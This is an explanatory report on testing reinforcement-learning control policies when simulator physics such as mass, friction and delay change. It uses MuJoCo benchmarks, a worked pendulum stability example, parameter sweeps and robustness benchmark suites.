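# Testing continuous-control reinforcement learning policies under changed physics, and what deterministic benchmarks miss

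## What is being tested when a trained policy meets changed physics?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so that it collects reward. In continuous control, its actions are real numbers, usually the torques that motors apply at a robot's joints. Learning takes many trials, so most of it happens in a physics simulator, whose designers must choose values for physical properties such as the mass of the shin, the friction of the floor and the stiffness of the knee. A real robot's values will differ from these, and they change as its motors wear and its load varies. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this mismatch as a reason to test agents under conditions different from those in which they trained. The basic test is to change some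 of the simulator's values after training and measure how much of the agent's performance remains.

### Physical parameters in the transition rule

Agent and environment interact in time steps. At each step the agent observes the state s, or as much of it as its sensors show, and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and hands out a reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps what it observes to an action. An episode is one run of the task, which ends with some event such as a fall or when time runs out, and the return is the sum of the rewards collected in it. (Training algorithms mostly maximise a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. The figure that researchers report is usually the plain one.)

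The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in s′ after taking action a in state s. Mass and friction do not appear in that notation, although P depends on them. To bring them into view, collect the physical parameters in a list θ and write

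P_θ(s′ | s, a).

*Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) uses the same device with the letter z. A block on a frictionless track is about the simplest example, with θ containing only the mass m. Pushing the block with force a for a short time Δt changes its velocity from v to v + (a/m)Δt. If the mass doubles, the same push from the same state changes the velocity half as much. This is a dynamics shift, a change in how the world responds to the same state and action.

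Let J(π, θ) be the average return of policy π when the parameters are θ, and let θ₀ be the default values, which define the nominal environment. Standard training looks for a policy that makes J(π, θ₀) large. A test under changed physics freezes that policy and estimates J(π, θ) at other values of θ, often many of them in a parameter sweep. Zhao and colleagues observe that reporting only the training return implicitly assumes that the parameters will be the same at test time as in training.

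The list θ can be long. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) rescales body mass, joint damping, sliding friction and motor torque across the parts of four simulated robots, which gives 8 to 36 parameters depending on the robot. A mass scale of 0.5 halves the mass of every link. An ordinary policy receives positions and velocities but not these parameters, so it can detect that a leg has become heavier only from how the leg moves. Some researchers add the parameters to the policy's input, as in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions*, but the standard tasks leave them out.

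### The MuJoCo tasks

MuJoCo ("Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact") is a physics engine for robotics and biomechanics. DeepMind bought it in 2021 and made it open source the following year. Most researchers use it through Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym library. *Gymnasium* (Kwiatkowski, Towers and colleagues, 2024) presents the library as a standard interface between learning algorithms and environments. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview lists eleven tasks built on the engine, and five of them recur in robustness tests.

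InvertedPendulum is a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. Hopper is a torso on a single leg, and Walker2d adds a second leg. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner. These four move only within a vertical plane, while Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. The settings below are the version 5 defaults listed in the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah* and *Ant* pages. "Speed" means forward velocity, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared actions, which penalizes using the motors hard.

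| Task | Numbers observed | Actions | Reward per step | Episode ends early if | Scale of start noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 1 force | 1 while upright | pole tilts past 0.2 radians | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 torques | 1 + speed − 0.001‖a‖² | torso drops below 0.7 or tilts past 0.2 radians | 0.005 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 torques | 1 + speed − 0.001‖a‖² | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 or tilt passes 1 radian | 0.005 |
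| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 torques | speed − 0.1‖a‖² | never | 0.1 |
| Ant | 105 | 8 torques | 1 + speed − 0.5‖a‖² − a contact penalty | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 | 0.1 |

The observations are heights, angles and velocities, and Ant's also include 78 readings of the external forces on its body parts. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time for Hopper and fifty seconds for HalfCheetah.

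As the reward column shows, Hopper's return combines survival with speed. A Hopper that stands upright for the whole episode earns about 1,000, while one that falls at step 200 loses any reward from the remaining 800 steps. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus and its episodes don't end early, so a stumble only slows it down. The same mishap can therefore reduce the return by very different proportions in the two tasks.

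θ₀ is also not a measurement of a real machine. The default Ant, for example, is 75 cm tall and weighs about 911 grams. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9; the maintainers set both to 1.9 in version 5. Running a policy trained on version 4 in version 5 therefore introduces a small dynamics shift that nobody designed as a test.

The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used these tasks. It says current training algorithms such as TD3 and SAC can solve even the hardest of them, and concludes that the field needs more complex environments. Changing the physics of an existing task is another way to create a hard test.

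### Shifts, noise and new goals

Many things besides θ can change between training and testing, and people use the word "robustness" for all of them. Zhao and colleagues sort these changes by splitting the environment into three parts: an actuator that turns the chosen action into a force, the body's dynamics, which turn that force into the next state, and a sensor that turns the state into an observation. Each part has parameters, which stay fixed while the agent is in that environment, and can also have noise, which takes a new random value at every step.

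A heavier torso or a slippery floor changes a parameter of the dynamics, while a worn motor changes a parameter of the actuator. Both count as dynamics shifts here because, in either case, the same action by the policy in the same state now leads to a different next state. A steady wind would also be a parameter, but gusts that vary from step to step are noise in the dynamics.

Observation noise doesn't change the physics. If a joint sensor jitters, the leg still responds to torques as it did in training, and only the policy's reading of it is wrong. A policy that copes with jitter can act on inaccurate readings, but this test doesn't show whether it can control a body whose dynamics have changed.

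Changing the goal alters the reward but not the physics. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a second collection of MuJoCo tasks, separates the two by calling the physical model a "domain" and what the agent must do with it a "task". Its humanoid has three tasks, stand, walk and run, with target speeds of 0, 1 and 10 metres per second. A policy that learned to stand but cannot run is not fragile in any useful sense, because it was never trained to run. A dynamics shift keeps the goal the same but may well change the best attainable return. A Hopper with twice the mass and the same motors may be slower under any policy, so part of a drop in return can reflect the robot's physical limits rather than a weakness in the policy.

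Terminology in the field is loose. The *Robust MuJoCo Tasks* page of Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark for robustness research, lists changes to state, action, reward and dynamics as separate types, which agrees with the division above. But it classifies an Ant setting with gravity at 14.715, one and a half times the Earth's, as "deterministic noise". In this report, a constant change in gravity is a changed parameter, not noise.

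### The Atari suite

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) uses games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, to test general ability, meaning whether one learning method can do well at many games that nobody designed with it in mind. It reports results on more than 55 games. The agent observes either the screen, a 210 by 160 pixel image, or the console's 128 bytes of memory. It chooses from at most eighteen discrete actions: do nothing, fire, move in one of eight directions, or move and fire together. Rewards come from the game's scoring, an episode normally lasts until the game is over, and the return is the score.

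Users of the Arcade Learning Environment can't change a mass or friction coefficient, because each game's program determines how objects such as balls move and bounce. The closest equivalent to θ is the set of game modes and difficulty levels that some cartridges offered to human players. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) made these available to agents in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, these settings can change a game's dynamics. Breakout has twelve modes and two difficulty levels, while Asterix has one of each. The suite now also accepts continuous joystick actions, but it uses thresholds to convert them into the same discrete events.

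### What "deterministic" can mean

Critics call the Atari suite deterministic, and the word covers three separate properties.

Some benchmarks have a fixed starting state, so every episode begins in exactly the same situation. The original Atari suite worked this way because the console had no source of randomness. The standard MuJoCo tasks vary the starting state slightly. In Hopper, for example, each initial position and velocity varies by at most 0.005 around its default value. The designers of OpenAI Gym added this variation to simplify data gathering and counter overfitting, according to *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2021). Tassa and colleagues also vary the starting state in the Control Suite's tasks, so that agents cannot succeed with a memorised solution.

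The second property is that transitions are deterministic. The same state and action always lead to the same next state, so P_θ(s′ | s, a) reduces to a function, s′ = f_θ(s, a). This held for almost all games in the original Atari suite, and it also holds for the standard MuJoCo tasks. The engine's developers write in MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter that "MuJoCo simulations are deterministic". *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023) tested this directly by taking states from an agent's training runs, trying 30 actions in each, and repeating every state-action pair 100 times. The outcomes varied so little relative to the normal spread of states that the paper concludes the tasks are deterministic for all practical purposes.

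Repeating a simulation exactly requires the simulator's complete internal state, including the previous accelerations from which the contact solver starts its search. The developers warn that without these accelerations, tiny numerical differences can grow exponentially until two runs diverge. Results also change slightly between versions of the engine. The transitions are still deterministic, but "the same state" has to include more than the positions and velocities in the observation.

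The remaining property is that the physical parameters, θ, stay the same in every episode of training and testing. Both suites have this property by default. A Gymnasium user can load a model file with a heavier torso, and an Atari user can select another game mode, but the standard benchmark score uses neither option. In the hard version of the Control Suite's point-mass task, however, the mapping from controls to directions of movement changes at random in each episode, and an agent without memory cannot solve it. Tassa and colleagues left that task out of their benchmarking set.

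| Benchmark, default settings | Fixed start | Deterministic transitions | Fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Atari suite | yes | yes, in almost all games | yes |
| Atari suite, version 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Standard MuJoCo tasks | no, slight noise | yes | yes |

The middle row reflects sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues introduced. At each step, the environment may repeat the previous action instead of the agent's new one, with a probability of 25% in version 5. The Farama Foundation still registers a version 4 variant without sticky actions and describes it as the most popular.

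An environment can have random transitions or varying parameters without having both. Version 5 of the Atari suite has random transitions but fixed parameters. If a Hopper's torso mass changed between episodes, its parameters would vary, but its transitions within each episode would still be deterministic.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that deterministic benchmarks understate the robustness problem may mean that they hide fragility. A policy that would collapse at the first small disturbance can still score high if nothing unexpected happens in the test. Machado and colleagues make this complaint about the original Atari suite. It could not distinguish agents with closed-loop control, which choose each action from the observed state and so can correct errors, from agents that had in effect memorised a sequence of actions. A high-scoring policy that fails under a mild perturbation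 would be evidence of this hidden fragility.

The claim can also be about rankings, namely that deterministic benchmarks hide the advantage of robust methods. Training for robustness may lower performance in the nominal environment, and a benchmark confined to that environment measures the loss but not the benefit. Machado and colleagues reproduce a case from Hausknecht and Stone, who compared two versions of one Atari-playing agent. The version trained with random perturbations scored worse in the deterministic games but held up better once the games became random. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that choosing continuous-control algorithms by training return picks the wrong ones. To support this claim, an experiment needs to show that the order of the methods changes, or at least the gap between them, because a fall in scores that affected every method equally would leave the ranking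 intact.

On a third reading, the benchmarks omit the changes that matter because they keep parameters such as mass fixed. A suite could randomise every transition and still have this problem, and the complaint applies to the standard MuJoCo tasks as much as to Atari. Policies that withstand step-by-step noise but fail when a parameter changes would support it. How serious the omission is depends on what the score is for. Zhao and colleagues allow that training and test conditions may really be the same for some tasks, including Atari games, because the agent is tested on the game it practised. But a simulated robot usually stands in for a real one, whose mass and friction the simulator can only approximate.

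## Why can two policies with the same score differ once a mass changes?

A policy's return reflects only the states it visited during the test. If nothing disturbs the robot, these may be a small part of the states it could reach, and two policies that do equally well in them can behave very differently in others. A pendulum simple enough to solve by hand shows how.

Put a 1 kg point mass at the top of a massless rod 1 m long, and let a motor at the bottom pivot apply a torque u. Write θ for the tilt from vertical in radians, θ′ for its rate of change and θ″ for its acceleration. (The prime now marks a time derivative, not a next state.) The policy is

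u = −k_p·θ − k_d·θ′.

This is proportional-derivative (PD) control. The first term pushes the mass back in proportion to its tilt, and the second resists motion, like a damper. k_p and k_d are the controller's gains. With InvertedPendulum's reward and tilt limit of 0.2 radians, the maximum return is 1,000, which takes 20 seconds to reach at an assumed 50 steps a second.

### How much mass each controller can hold

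Gravity exerts a torque of m·g·l·sin θ on the tilted mass. For small tilts sin θ is nearly equal to θ, so the equation of motion becomes

m·l²·θ″ = m·g·l·θ + u.

Substituting the policy for u and collecting terms gives

m·l²·θ″ + k_d·θ′ + (k_p − m·g·l)·θ = 0.

This is the equation of a damped spring with stiffness k_p − m·g·l. The spring pulls the mass back towards upright if the stiffness is positive, but any tilt grows if it is negative. Balance therefore needs k_p greater than m·g·l, along with some damping. With g = 9.81 and l = 1, a 1 kg mass needs a k_p above 9.81.

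Two controllers with k_p = 12 and k_p = 30, both with k_d = 3, can each return the 1 kg mass to upright from rest at a tilt of 0.01 radians, and both earn 1,000. But the largest mass a controller can balance is k_p/(g·l), which is about 1.22 kg for the lower gain and 3.06 kg for the higher. With a 2 kg mass, the tilt under the low-gain controller passes 0.2 radians after about 2.5 seconds, for a return of roughly 125, while the high-gain controller still earns 1,000. Higher gravity lowers this mass limit. At 14.715, the value in Robust Gymnasium's Ant setting, the low-gain controller fails even with the original mass.

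Training on the nominal return gives no reason to prefer the higher gain. Adding Hopper's small penalty on squared actions would separate the two scores by far less than a point, and that difference would reflect effort rather than tolerance to mass. Something similar happens with learned policies. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) compared a standard training algorithm with one that trains against an adversary pushing on the robot. The paper left InvertedPendulum out of its learning curves because the task was easy and both methods earned similar rewards.

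Even a test with a changed mass can miss the difference. At 1.25 kg the low-gain controller is already unstable, but the tilt grows so slowly that the pendulum takes about 36 seconds to fall. The controller therefore still scores 1,000 in a 20-second episode.

Pinto and colleagues treat an error in the model as an extra force on the system. For the pendulum, adding Δm to the mass has the same effect as adding a torque of Δm·(g·l·θ − l²·θ″) to the original equation. The weight term, Δm·g·l·θ, always points the way the pendulum is leaning and grows with the tilt, whereas random noise would push in both directions and partly cancel.

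### Feedback and the deterministic score

The two controllers at least both use feedback. Under some conditions a score can't show even that.

If every episode starts in the same state and transitions are deterministic, a policy's actions from one episode can be recorded and replayed without looking at the state. Each action leads to the same next state as before, so the replay earns the same score. The best fixed sequence of actions therefore does at least as well as the best closed-loop policy. It cannot do better, because a fixed sequence is itself a policy that depends only on the time step. If a policy picks actions at random, at least one of the sequences it can produce scores at least as high as the policy's average. Standard methods of optimal control rely on this equivalence. For example, the method in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (Bertsekas, 2019) works backwards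 from the end of the task to find the best cost from every state, then forwards from the given start to find the best sequence.

When transitions are random, a fixed plan can score lower than a policy that observes the state, as a two-move example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. Moving up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. The agent must then go up in one state, or down in the other, to collect 30 points. A fixed plan that starts with "up" therefore makes the right second move half the time and averages 15, so the best fixed plan starts with "down" and collects a certain 20. A policy that observes the resulting state before its second move can start with "up" and collect 30 every time.

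In *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024) built on the deterministic case with algorithms that learn an action sequence instead of a policy. They used these algorithms to swing up a simulated pendulum without feedback and to handle two larger MuJoCo tasks. They note that feedback becomes essential in many problems with random or unstable dynamics.

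Balancing is unstable in just this way. Record the torques from a successful run, then replay them with the starting tilt moved by 0.001 radians. Both runs obey the same equation of motion with the same torques, so subtracting one from the other removes the torques altogether. The gap e between the two tilts follows

e″ = (g/l)·e.

Starting from rest, the error grows as e(t) = 0.001·cosh(3.13t), where 3.13 is the square root of g/l. It reaches 0.2 radians after about 1.9 seconds, when the replay has scored about 95 points out of 1,000. The equation no longer contains the controllers' gains, so recordings from the two controllers fail at the same moment. Making the initial error ten times smaller delays the fall by only 0.7 seconds.

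Replaying the recorded torques also fails when the mass changes, even if the starting state is identical. If the original run began at 0.01 radians with a 1 kg mass, its torques are slightly too weak for a 1.1 kg mass. This adds a driving term to the error equation, and the pendulum again falls after about 1.9 seconds. With feedback, even the low-gain controller balances the 1.1 kg mass.

In a balancing task, varying the starting state is therefore enough to expose a policy that only replays a fixed sequence of actions, and the standard InvertedPendulum varies it by 0.01 radians. But this variation doesn't distinguish a controller with k_p = 12 from one with k_p = 30. It can show that a policy uses feedback, but not how large a change in the physics that feedback can handle.

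Training without noise can also produce good feedback. In *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Parunandi and colleagues (2020) build a controller from a stored action sequence plus a linear correction for deviations from the expected path. They prove that, for small noise and smooth dynamics, the best feedback rule for the noiseless system is nearly optimal for the noisy one. The performance gap is of fourth order in the size of the noise, so halving the noise shrinks the gap about sixteenfold. But their theorem covers random disturbances that average to zero, not a mass that is wrong for the whole episode.

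### Why a higher gain is not simply better

So far k_p = 30 looks like the safer choice. That changes if the controller reacts late. Suppose that the torque at time t depends on the tilt and tilt rate τ seconds earlier, because of slow sensors or computation. For the 1 kg, 1 m pendulum,

θ″(t) = 9.81·θ(t) − k_p·θ(t − τ) − k_d·θ′(t − τ).

With a short delay the pendulum still settles. At the limit it swings for ever with constant amplitude, and beyond that the swings grow. To find the limit, substitute a steady oscillation θ = e^(iωt), where ω is its frequency in radians per second. The equation becomes

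k_p + i·k_d·ω = (ω² + 9.81)·e^(iωτ).

Two complex numbers are equal only if their sizes and their angles both match, so

k_p² + k_d²·ω² = (ω² + 9.81)² and tan(ωτ) = k_d·ω/k_p.

The first condition is a quadratic in ω² and fixes the frequency. The second then gives the delay.

| k_p, with k_d = 3 | Frequency ω at the limit | Angle ωτ | Longest tolerable delay τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.85 radians per second | 25° | 0.23 s |
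| 30 | 4.85 radians per second | 26° | 0.09 s |

One controller can hold two and a half times as much mass as the other but tolerates well under half as much delay. Their ranking from the 2 kg test reverses when the lag is 0.15 seconds and the mass is unchanged.

The lower gain tolerates a longer delay even when k_d is tuned for each gain instead of fixed at 3. Tuning raises the limits to about 0.29 seconds for the lower gain and 0.15 seconds for the higher one. *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the longest delay any PD controller can tolerate on this pendulum as √(2l/g), which is 0.45 seconds here. A controller can approach that limit only by lowering k_p towards 9.81, where it can no longer carry any extra mass.

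Some of this fragility comes from the task itself. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) derives a lower bound on how much any controller for a delayed balancing system must amplify sensor noise at its worst frequency. For this pendulum, the bound is e^(3.13τ), where τ is the delay in seconds, so with a delay of 0.2 seconds the amplification is at least 1.9. Shorter pendulums fall faster and have a higher bound, which is why a pencil is harder to balance on a fingertip than a broom.

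### Stability margins

Control engineers calculate these tolerances, which they call stability margins, before they run any test. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines the gain margin as the range of factors by which the strength of the feedback loop can change before the system becomes unstable. Gravity's torque on the pendulum and its resistance to acceleration are both proportional to its mass, so doubling the mass has the same effect as halving both gains. A weak motor also reduces the strength of the loop, so it uses up the same margin. The low-gain controller stays stable down to 82% of its nominal strength and the high-gain one down to 33%, and the reciprocals of those figures give the mass limits of 1.22 and 3.06 kg.

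The phase margin is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that the loop can take before it becomes unstable. It appears in the table as ωτ and is almost the same for both controllers. *Adaptive Control* (2024) converts it to a delay by dividing it by the frequency at which the loop returns a signal at its original size. That frequency is 2.6 times higher for the high-gain controller, so the same delay uses up 2.6 times as much phase margin.

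Another measure covers changes in strength and lag together. It is the smallest distance, over all frequencies, between the loop's response and −1, the value at which an oscillation sustains itself. *Adaptive Control* recommends a distance of at least 0.5 and accepts 0.4 as a minimum. The distance is 0.22 for the low-gain controller and 0.45 for the high-gain controller, so only the high-gain controller meets the minimum, although both score 1,000.

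Combined changes deserve a separate measure because they can do damage that neither change does alone. Seiler and colleagues construct a feedback loop with a respectable phase margin (45°) and gain margin (0.2 to 2.1) that still becomes unstable when gain and lag both change slightly. They warn that automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers may find such designs, which hand-tuned controllers were usually too simple to reach. *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives a more everyday example, using a PD model of people balancing a simulated stick. With a reaction delay of roughly 0.3 seconds, the shortest stick the model can balance is about 0.7 m long, but this rises to about 1.7 m if the proportional gain may also be 10% off.

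### What contacts and neural policies add

The pendulum never touches anything, so its dynamics change smoothly with its state. A Hopper's foot hits the floor at every stride, and its velocity into the ground drops to zero at once. *Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual linear approximation then fails. A slightly disturbed leg lands slightly earlier or later than an undisturbed one, and between the two landings the legs move under different dynamics. A saltation matrix corrects for this timing difference as well as for the jump in velocity. It is not enough when two feet land together, because a small disturbance can change which foot lands first. Changing a Hopper's mass therefore changes when it lands as well as how its torques balance, and no inequality as short as k_p > m·g·l gives its limit.

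Real and simulated motors also have a maximum output, which the linear example leaves out. If the pendulum's motor could supply at most 3 newton-metres, no policy could stop a 3 kg mass from falling if it started at rest more than about 0.1 radians from upright.

A PD controller also has the same gains in every state, whereas a neural network can respond strongly to a tilt in one posture and weakly, or in the wrong direction, in another. Good behaviour near the states it visited in training is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Simple policies can have the same problem. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear and other simple policies that matched neural networks on most of the MuJoCo tasks. Their walker moved well from its usual upright start but fell after small perturbations. They attribute this to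 the narrow range of starting states, which produced policies "good only where they tend to visit during training".

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical runs separate, under trained neural policies. For the replayed pendulum this exponent is 3.13 per second, and for either delay-free PD controller it is negative, since nearby runs converge. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, policies trained with SAC and TD3 also had negative exponents. On the Control Suite's walking and running tasks, the exponents were positive for every algorithm tested. In one walking example, changing the initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after 50 steps and a different total reward.

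Runs that separate don't necessarily end in a fall, because they can stay within a region where the robot still walks well. Young and Pugeault also perturbed the state only once, whereas a changed mass acts at every step, so we can't tell from their result how much mass a robot under such a policy can carry. But the result does show that we can't safely assume a walking robot's runs under a neural policy will converge as they do in the PD example.

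An engineer also cannot simply compute margins for such a policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, finds that combining the classical guarantees for delayed systems with learned controllers remains largely unresolved. *React to Surprises* (2025) restricts the form of the network so that every policy it can represent is stable, while trying to give up as little performance as possible. An ordinary trained policy has no such guarantee, so testing is the practical way to find its limits.

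## How is a physical-parameter test run and scored?

For the pendulum, an inequality gave the heaviest mass each controller could hold. Researchers look for such limits in a neural policy by running a parameter sweep. The sweep is easy to automate, but it is hard to decide which parameters to vary, how far to vary them, and how to reduce hundreds of returns to one score. These decisions can change which of two policies ranks higher.

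### From a trained policy to a heatmap

Most tests vary mass, friction or both. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) changed Hopper's torso mass and friction because Pinto and colleagues had used those two. This avoided any suspicion that they had picked parameters to favor their own method. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm, they changed the damping and the gear ratio, which sets how much torque a motor command produces.

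Each parameter needs a range, either in physical units or as multiples of the default. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the mass and static friction of every body by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. Eleven evenly spaced factors for each give a grid of 121 settings, or cells. With three parameters, ten values each already make 1,000 cells. Varying one parameter at a time would take only 30, but it would miss changes that do little harm alone and a lot together, like those in gain and lag in Seiler and colleagues' feedback loop.

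After training, the tester freezes the policy's weights for the duration of the test. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) makes this part of its definition of robustness, which requires a policy to maintain its performance without further training.

The tester then edits the simulator's model, which can introduce small errors. MuJoCo stores a body's mass and rotational inertia separately, so a script that doubles only the mass makes the torso harder to push but no harder to spin about its own centre. A real payload would usually change both mass and inertia.

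The starting state varies a little, so the tester runs several episodes at each setting and averages their returns to estimate J(π, θ). The tester must then repeat the whole sweep for policies trained from other random seeds. A seed determines the network's initial weights and the random choices during training, so the same algorithm produces different policies from different seeds. Herremans and colleagues train with five seeds and run each resulting policy for 20 episodes per setting.

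Varying one parameter gives a curve of return against parameter value, often with a band showing the spread between seeds. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares methods using such curves. Varying two parameters gives a heatmap, where each cell's colour shows its average return. Results for three parameters can't be plotted as simply, so readers depend on summary scores.

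### Training at one value or over a range

What a sweep measures depends on how the policy was trained. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* trains every agent for 1.5 million steps with the default physics and varies the parameters only at test time. The curve therefore shows how well each policy tolerates changes in physics that it never encountered in training.

Other methods train over an uncertainty set, a range of parameter values fixed in advance. The simplest is domain randomisation, which draws new values from the set for each training episode. A test over that same set measures how well the policy handles conditions it trained on. That is reasonable if the real robot's mass is sure to lie in the range, but the score gives no information about masses outside it. A plot that shows a nominally trained policy beside a randomised one is also an unequal comparison,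 since only the randomised policy has trained under the test conditions. Zouitine and colleagues address this by benchmarking robust methods that can sample the whole set during training and leaving out methods that train only in the nominal simulator.

Testing on conditions absent from training is more demanding. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a policy on a limited set of environments and test it on unseen ones with different dynamics. They also use the policy's returns in a third group, the validation environments, to adjust the training reward. These environments therefore influence the policy even though it never trains in them, so only the test group can give an independent score. In *Quantification before Selection*, Xu, Ma and Li (2022) also define separate parameter ranges for training,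 validation and testing.

A test sweep can easily become validation by accident. *UACER* (2025) describes a sweep after every five rounds of training, with the average return over all settings plotted as a learning curve. This is a good way to see when robustness appears. But anyone who used such a curve to choose which version of the policy to keep would be using the sweep for validation, and would need new settings for the final score.

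### The M2TD3 scenarios

Many later tests take their parameter ranges from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022), which introduces M2TD3, a version of the TD3 algorithm that trains for the worst case in an uncertainty set. The paper tests M2TD3 on 19 scenarios built from six MuJoCo environments. The number in a scenario's name is the number of parameters that vary. HalfCheetah 1 varies friction, HalfCheetah 2 adds the torso's mass, and HalfCheetah 3 adds the mass of the back thigh.

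| Environment and parameter | Default | Range | Range as a multiple of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, friction | 0.4 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.25–10 |
| Ant, torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.3–9.1 |
| Ant, front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01–3.0 | 0.25–75 |
| Hopper, friction | 1.00 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.1–3 |
| Hopper, torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.03–0.85 |
| InvertedPendulum, pole mass | 4.90 | 1.0–31.0 | 0.2–6.3 |

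Tanabe and colleagues test ten evenly spaced values of each parameter, so varying one, two or three parameters gives a grid of 10, 100 or 1,000 cells. They train ten policies per method and run each policy for 30 episodes in every cell. With three parameters, that comes to 30,000 episodes per policy. At 1,000 steps per episode, testing one policy could take 30 million simulated steps, six times as many as training it took.

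These ranges are wide, and most are lopsided. Of the ten friction values for HalfCheetah, one is below the default and nine are above it, so the average over the grid mostly measures running on a high-friction floor. Spacing the values by equal ratios instead of equal differences would put four of them below the default. The torso masses for Ant are lopsided in the same way. In Hopper 2 and Hopper 3, every torso mass tested is below the default, which is the mass used in nominal training. These two ranges suit a method that trains on the whole set, but they don't test what happens when a standard Hopper becomes somewhat heavier.

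### What the benchmark suites standardise

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) packages this kind of test for six tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, InvertedPendulum and HumanoidStandup. Its uncertainty sets, based on the M2TD3 scenarios, vary one, two or three parameters, except that InvertedPendulum has no three-parameter set. A second group of sets, following Pinto and colleagues, applies external forces from −3 to 3 in each direction to points such as Hopper's foot.

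The suite also defines much of the test procedure. According to the code page of SuReLI, the group behind it, users can read the current parameters and set new ones at the start of an episode or partway through. Ready-made evaluation sets divide each parameter's range into ten, giving 1,000 environments when three parameters vary. Other components add domain randomisation or an adversary to any task. Zouitine and colleagues use ten seeds and five episodes per setting in their own comparison.

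Shared code doesn't remove every discrepancy. The RRLS paper lists the friction range of HalfCheetah 1 as 0.1 to 3.0, while Tanabe and colleagues list it as 0.1 to 4.0. Two papers could therefore report worst-case returns for "HalfCheetah 1" from different tests. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), which follows the M2TD3 protocol, avoids this problem by listing its ranges in full.

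*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of disturbance. The paper describes more than sixty tasks, and the benchmark's current documentation puts the number at 170 or more. The tasks include robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of agents as well as the MuJoCo walkers. A module called a disruptor can alter what the agent observes, the action it takes, or the environment itself. It can add random noise, make adversarial changes, shift the robot's internal dynamics (by changing its torso mass, for example) or disturb its surroundings, and it can do so at every step, once per episode or at other intervals.

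Gu and colleagues distinguish "in-training" evaluation, where the disruptor is active during both training and testing, from "post-training" evaluation, where it is active only during testing. Their experiments with changed gravity, wind and body shape are in-training. It matters which type a result from their suite comes from, because it determines whether the policy had trained with the disturbance. The suite standardises how to create a disturbance much more than how to score the outcome. Its usual measure is performance in the environment where the policy runs, though they also mention average return, worst-case return and risk-sensitive measures as alternatives.

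The newest of these efforts, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), starts from the training methods. It puts 17 algorithms behind one interface and evaluates them under 273 configurations of perturbations, including delays in the control loop. Sharing the algorithms addresses the problem that two papers may implement the "same" baseline differently, which shared tasks alone can't fix.

### One set of returns, several winners

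Suppose a tester runs two policies at each of five multiples of a robot's original mass. The average returns below are invented for this example.

| Mass factor | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1,200 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Policy B | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,400 | 2,200 | 2,000 |

Write R_k for a policy's average return at setting k, and K for the number of settings. The mean return is

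(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K.

It comes to 2,400 for A and 2,160 for B, so A wins. This is the natural score for someone who expects to meet each of the five masses equally often. The worst-case return is

min over k of R_k,

which is 1,200 for A and 2,000 for B, so B wins. Someone who has to guarantee a minimum level of performance would choose B.

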